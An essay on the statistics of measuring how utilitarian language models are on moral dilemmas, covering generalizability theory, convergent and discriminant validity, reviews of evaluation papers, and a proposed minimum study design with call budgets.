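Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each answer as a sample from all the answers a researcher could have collected. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers can use it to estimate how much of the variation in answers comes from the models, the dilemmas, the forms of the question and the repeated runs.

If every model gets the same questions, it doesn't matter that some dilemmas or forms draw more utilitarian answers from all of them. The comparison goes wrong when a dilemma or form affects one model more than another. With k dilemmas, f forms and n runs of each question, the error variance of a model's average is:

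- error = A/k + F/f + I/(kf) + W/(kfn)

A is the variance from models responding differently to certain dilemmas, as when one model is unusually utilitarian about assisted dying. F is the variance from models responding differently to certain forms, as when one leans towards "yes" and another towards "no". I is the variance from models responding differently to specific combinations of dilemma and form, and W is the variance between answers to identical requests.

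Extra runs reduce only the last term. Extra dilemmas reduce every term except F/f, so a study with thousands of dilemmas and one wording still has the full error from that wording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about model-graded tests, where adding questions does not reduce the error from the choice of grader.

A published interval may cover only some sources of variation. The intervals in *GYROval* account for the choice of its 225 scenarios but explicitly exclude the choice of prompt. They are accurate for what they cover, but too narrow for a claim about how a model would answer under other wordings.

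### Why repeats help least

Suppose models' true utilitarian rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 0.01. Let A be 0.04, F 0.01, I 0.03 and W 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It equals 1 when there is no measurement error.

| Design | Dilemmas | Forms | Runs | Calls per model | Standard error | Coefficient |
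|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 20 | 4 | 5 | 400 | 7.2 points | 0.66 |
| Twice the runs | 20 | 4 | 10 | 800 | 7.1 points | 0.67 |
| Twice the dilemmas | 40 | 4 | 5 | 800 | 6.2 points | 0.72 |
| Twice the forms | 20 | 8 | 5 | 800 | 6.0 points | 0.74 |
| Twice the dilemmas and forms, one run | 40 | 8 | 1 | 320 | 5.2 points | 0.79 |

The last design is the most precise and the cheapest. But a single run can't show how much of the remaining error comes from chance, so a team should run at least some questions twice.

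The variances in the table are invented, but a study of real models found the same pattern. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. It used five question formats and repeated each question five times. For the five models with complete data, the coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the number of repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516.

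Wording does not always matter this much. In Messing's analysis, differences between prompts accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on a safety test and 2.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Most of the safety items were clearly safe and MMLU questions have right answers, whereas a moral dilemma often leaves a model nearly tied between answers, where small changes have the most effect. A team shouldn't assume its study will resemble either case. Messing recommends a small pilot to find the main sources of error before spending the rest of the budget.

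The coefficient is hard to estimate with few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports 0.251 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A team comparing two or three models would do better to report the differences between them, with standard errors.

Coefficients from different studies may also measure different things. Huang reports values from 0.79 to 0.97, far above Hung's, for how well one form of a rating question preserves a model's ordering of the dilemmas. If all the models order the dilemmas in much the same way, these values can be high even when the differences between models are unreliable. Hung's coefficient measures only the part of the ordering that distinguishes one model from another.

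### Convergent and discriminant validity

A precise score can still measure the wrong property. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different properties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

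For convergent validity, the measures must not share the same artifact. Two yes/no questions may agree only because the model answers "no" to both. In Hung's data, a forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the model's prediction of its own forced choice. Its correlations with two formats that looked for the point at which a model would give up a reward were −0.29 and 0.01. A researcher who used only the first pair would have seen near-perfect agreement. (Hung could not completely rule out a scoring error in the format behind the negative correlation.)

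A study of dilemmas should compare balanced choices, ratings and answers in the model's own words. Huang found that these three methods agreed well across dilemmas. A claim that one model is more utilitarian than another also requires all three methods to rank that model as more utilitarian.

Discriminant validity requires cases that separate utilitarian choices from other tendencies:

- **A preference for acting or holding back.** In half the dilemmas, the utilitarian option should be to do nothing. A model that simply prefers inaction will score high on those and low on the rest.
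- **Indifference to harm.** Cases of harm that achieves nothing, like the congruent dilemmas in process dissociation, can show whether a high utilitarian score reflects a weak objection to harm.
- **Trouble with the format.** The same cases have an obvious answer, so they also show whether the model can use the labels correctly.

Researchers have to define "utilitarian" before deciding whether scores on sacrificial dilemmas should agree with scores on cases of helping strangers. If the term means caring equally about everyone's welfare, the scores should agree. If it means only a willingness to accept harm for a greater benefit, they need not.

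### Where the proposals differ

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) separates a broad background concept, a precise version of that concept, the instrument that measures it and the individual measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. A study does this when it moves from "utilitarian" to a set of trolley questions without first defining the term precisely. They also argue that setting out the concept lets people with other expertise join the debate about it. For moral tests, these people would include philosophers. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, makes the same argument.

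For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 tests of language models. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The paper makes eight recommendations: define the property, measure only that property, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for the possibility that models have already seen the questions, use statistics, analyze errors and justify the test's validity. It also recommends measuring the parts of a compound property separately. For utilitarianism, this would mean separate scores for accepting harm and for impartial helping.

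Himmelreich draws six lessons specifically for moral tests. Five appear in the table of requirements: preregistration, several prompts, several dates, a record of the server code and an analysis of non-responses. The sixth, to distinguish safety behavior from moral reasoning, is the hardest to follow because a researcher who sees only the reply often can't tell why a model refused.

His advice on non-responses conflicts slightly with that of Bean and colleagues, who suggest allowing retries to separate formatting problems from poor performance. Retries make sense in a mathematics test, but in a moral test they can hide refusals. A team can follow both pieces of advice by scoring the first reply and reporting any retries separately.

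A larger disagreement is whether verdicts are worth measuring at all. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that evaluations should examine the quality of a model's reasoning. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, Haas and colleagues make a similar argument in a *Nature* paper. They want to test whether a model responds to morally relevant considerations, using unfamiliar questions designed to make the expected answer hard to guess. They also want researchers to vary the wording and format, and to change both relevant and irrelevant details of each case. For example, protecting a surprise party may make a lie to a spouse acceptable, but the day of the week is irrelevant.

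*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tests models by changing only irrelevant details. Each model lists the morally relevant features of a case, first as written and then with an unrelated story, extra details or an old chat added. Software compares the meaning of the two lists, so the test requires neither a correct answer nor a second model as judge. Across 1,000 cases, the additions often changed how many features the eight models listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar.

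A model that listed "harm" and "fairness" for every case would also look stable, so the method relies on separate evidence that models do well on the original cases. Changing relevant details in the cases, as Haas and colleagues propose, would expose such a model. Neither method would show whether a model is utilitarian, since a deontologist and a utilitarian can notice the same features and weigh them differently.

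Haas and colleagues also argue that moral norms vary too much across cultures for one test to suit everyone. Researchers who only classify choices don't need to judge which choice is right, but they still have to decide which moral rule each dilemma involves. Their labels may not suit a culture that doesn't recognize that rule.

### Objections to a stricter standard

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets an answer to only one wording, so if the wording changes the advice, that matters to them even if the researcher calls it an artifact. Suppose a model recommends the utilitarian option 90% of the time when users ask "Should I?" and 10% of the time when they ask a rarer equivalent question. Weighting the two wordings equally gives an average of 50%, but if 95% of users choose the common wording, 86% of the advice will be utilitarian.

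A study of advice should draw its wordings from real conversations and weight each one by how often people use it. Oh and Demberg point out that real applications don't ask models for their opinions in multiple-choice surveys. A study of a model's stance needs balanced question forms instead. Both kinds of study should publish the result for each form, because an average can hide a reversal between forms.

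Full crossing can also be expensive, and a team can get most of the benefit without asking every version of every question. In Messing's safety test, using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Running every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times would cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

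A study of a model's general tendency would gain more from testing many dilemmas than from repeating a few. Himmelreich suggests 100 requests for each combination of model, dilemma and wording, which comes to 3,200 calls for his four models, two dilemmas and four main wordings. The same number of calls would cover 100 dilemmas in eight forms, once each, for every model. Himmelreich's repeats made sense because he was testing a claim about two particular dilemmas.

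Studies of people rarely meet these standards. People remember their recent answers, so researchers can't give one person the same dilemma in eight forms, though they can give different forms to different people. Kilov and colleagues balanced the order of the answers by reversing it on alternate stories. This requires fewer trials than showing every story both ways, but it ties each order to particular stories. They also excluded two participants who always picked the first option or always the second. The same rule would exclude some of the models that the earlier studies classified.

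The weaknesses of human studies are a reason to doubt their results too, but they don't make a biased comparison between models more accurate. They matter most for claims that a model is more utilitarian than people, which should be tested by giving both the same forms. A newer problem with online surveys is that participants may use language models to answer. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* cites a study in which as much as 45% of submissions were produced with a language model's help.

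### A minimum design

A small team comparing three models could start with 48 new dilemmas, 24 in which the utilitarian option is to act and 24 in which it is to hold back. Two people should independently agree on which option is utilitarian and which is deontological. The team then writes eight wordings of the question "What should the person do?", leaving out "Is it permissible?" because that is a different question.

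Each question has eight arrangements, because the options can be printed in two orders, the labels can be assigned in two ways, and the question can have either of two polarities. The labels should be symbols with no natural order, so that neither print order looks out of sequence. Researchers should reverse the polarity by naming the other course of action, rather than by replacing "approve" with "oppose".

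Combining every wording with every arrangement would produce 64 forms of each dilemma, or 3,072 questions. A Latin square reduces this to 384. Each dilemma uses every wording once and every arrangement once, and the pairing shifts by one place from each dilemma to the next. After eight dilemmas, every wording has appeared once with every arrangement. With this design, the team cannot measure how wording and arrangement interact within a single dilemma.

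| Part of the study | Cases | Forms of each | Repeats | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in the main dilemmas | 48 | 8 | 4 | 1,536 |
| Ratings of both courses, with the scale in both directions | The same 48 | 4 | 1 | 192 |
| Answers in the model's own words | The same 48 | 4 | 1 | 192 |
| Harm that achieves nothing | 16 | 8 | 1 | 128 |
| Impartial helping without a sacrifice | 16 | 8 | 1 | 128 |
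| Total | 80 | | | 2,176 |

Researchers should run two of the four repeats of the main questions on one date and the other two a few weeks later. Testing three models would take 6,528 calls, and having two other models classify the free answers would add 1,152. Hung made 11,528 calls in 102 minutes, so at that rate these calls would take a little over an hour. Models that reason at length would take longer and cost more. Writing and checking the 80 cases would probably take much longer than running them.

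With the invented variances used earlier, the 95% interval for the difference between two models would be about 13 points either way. The team could detect a large difference but should report a 5-point difference as unresolved. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 250 dilemmas and 65 wordings, even with one run of each question.

If the team has to save money, it should cut the repeats first. Using two repeats instead of four would halve the number of main calls and widen the interval only from 13.1 to 13.3 points. Halving the number of dilemmas would save as many calls but widen the interval to 15.8 points, and halving the number of wordings would widen it to 16.7.
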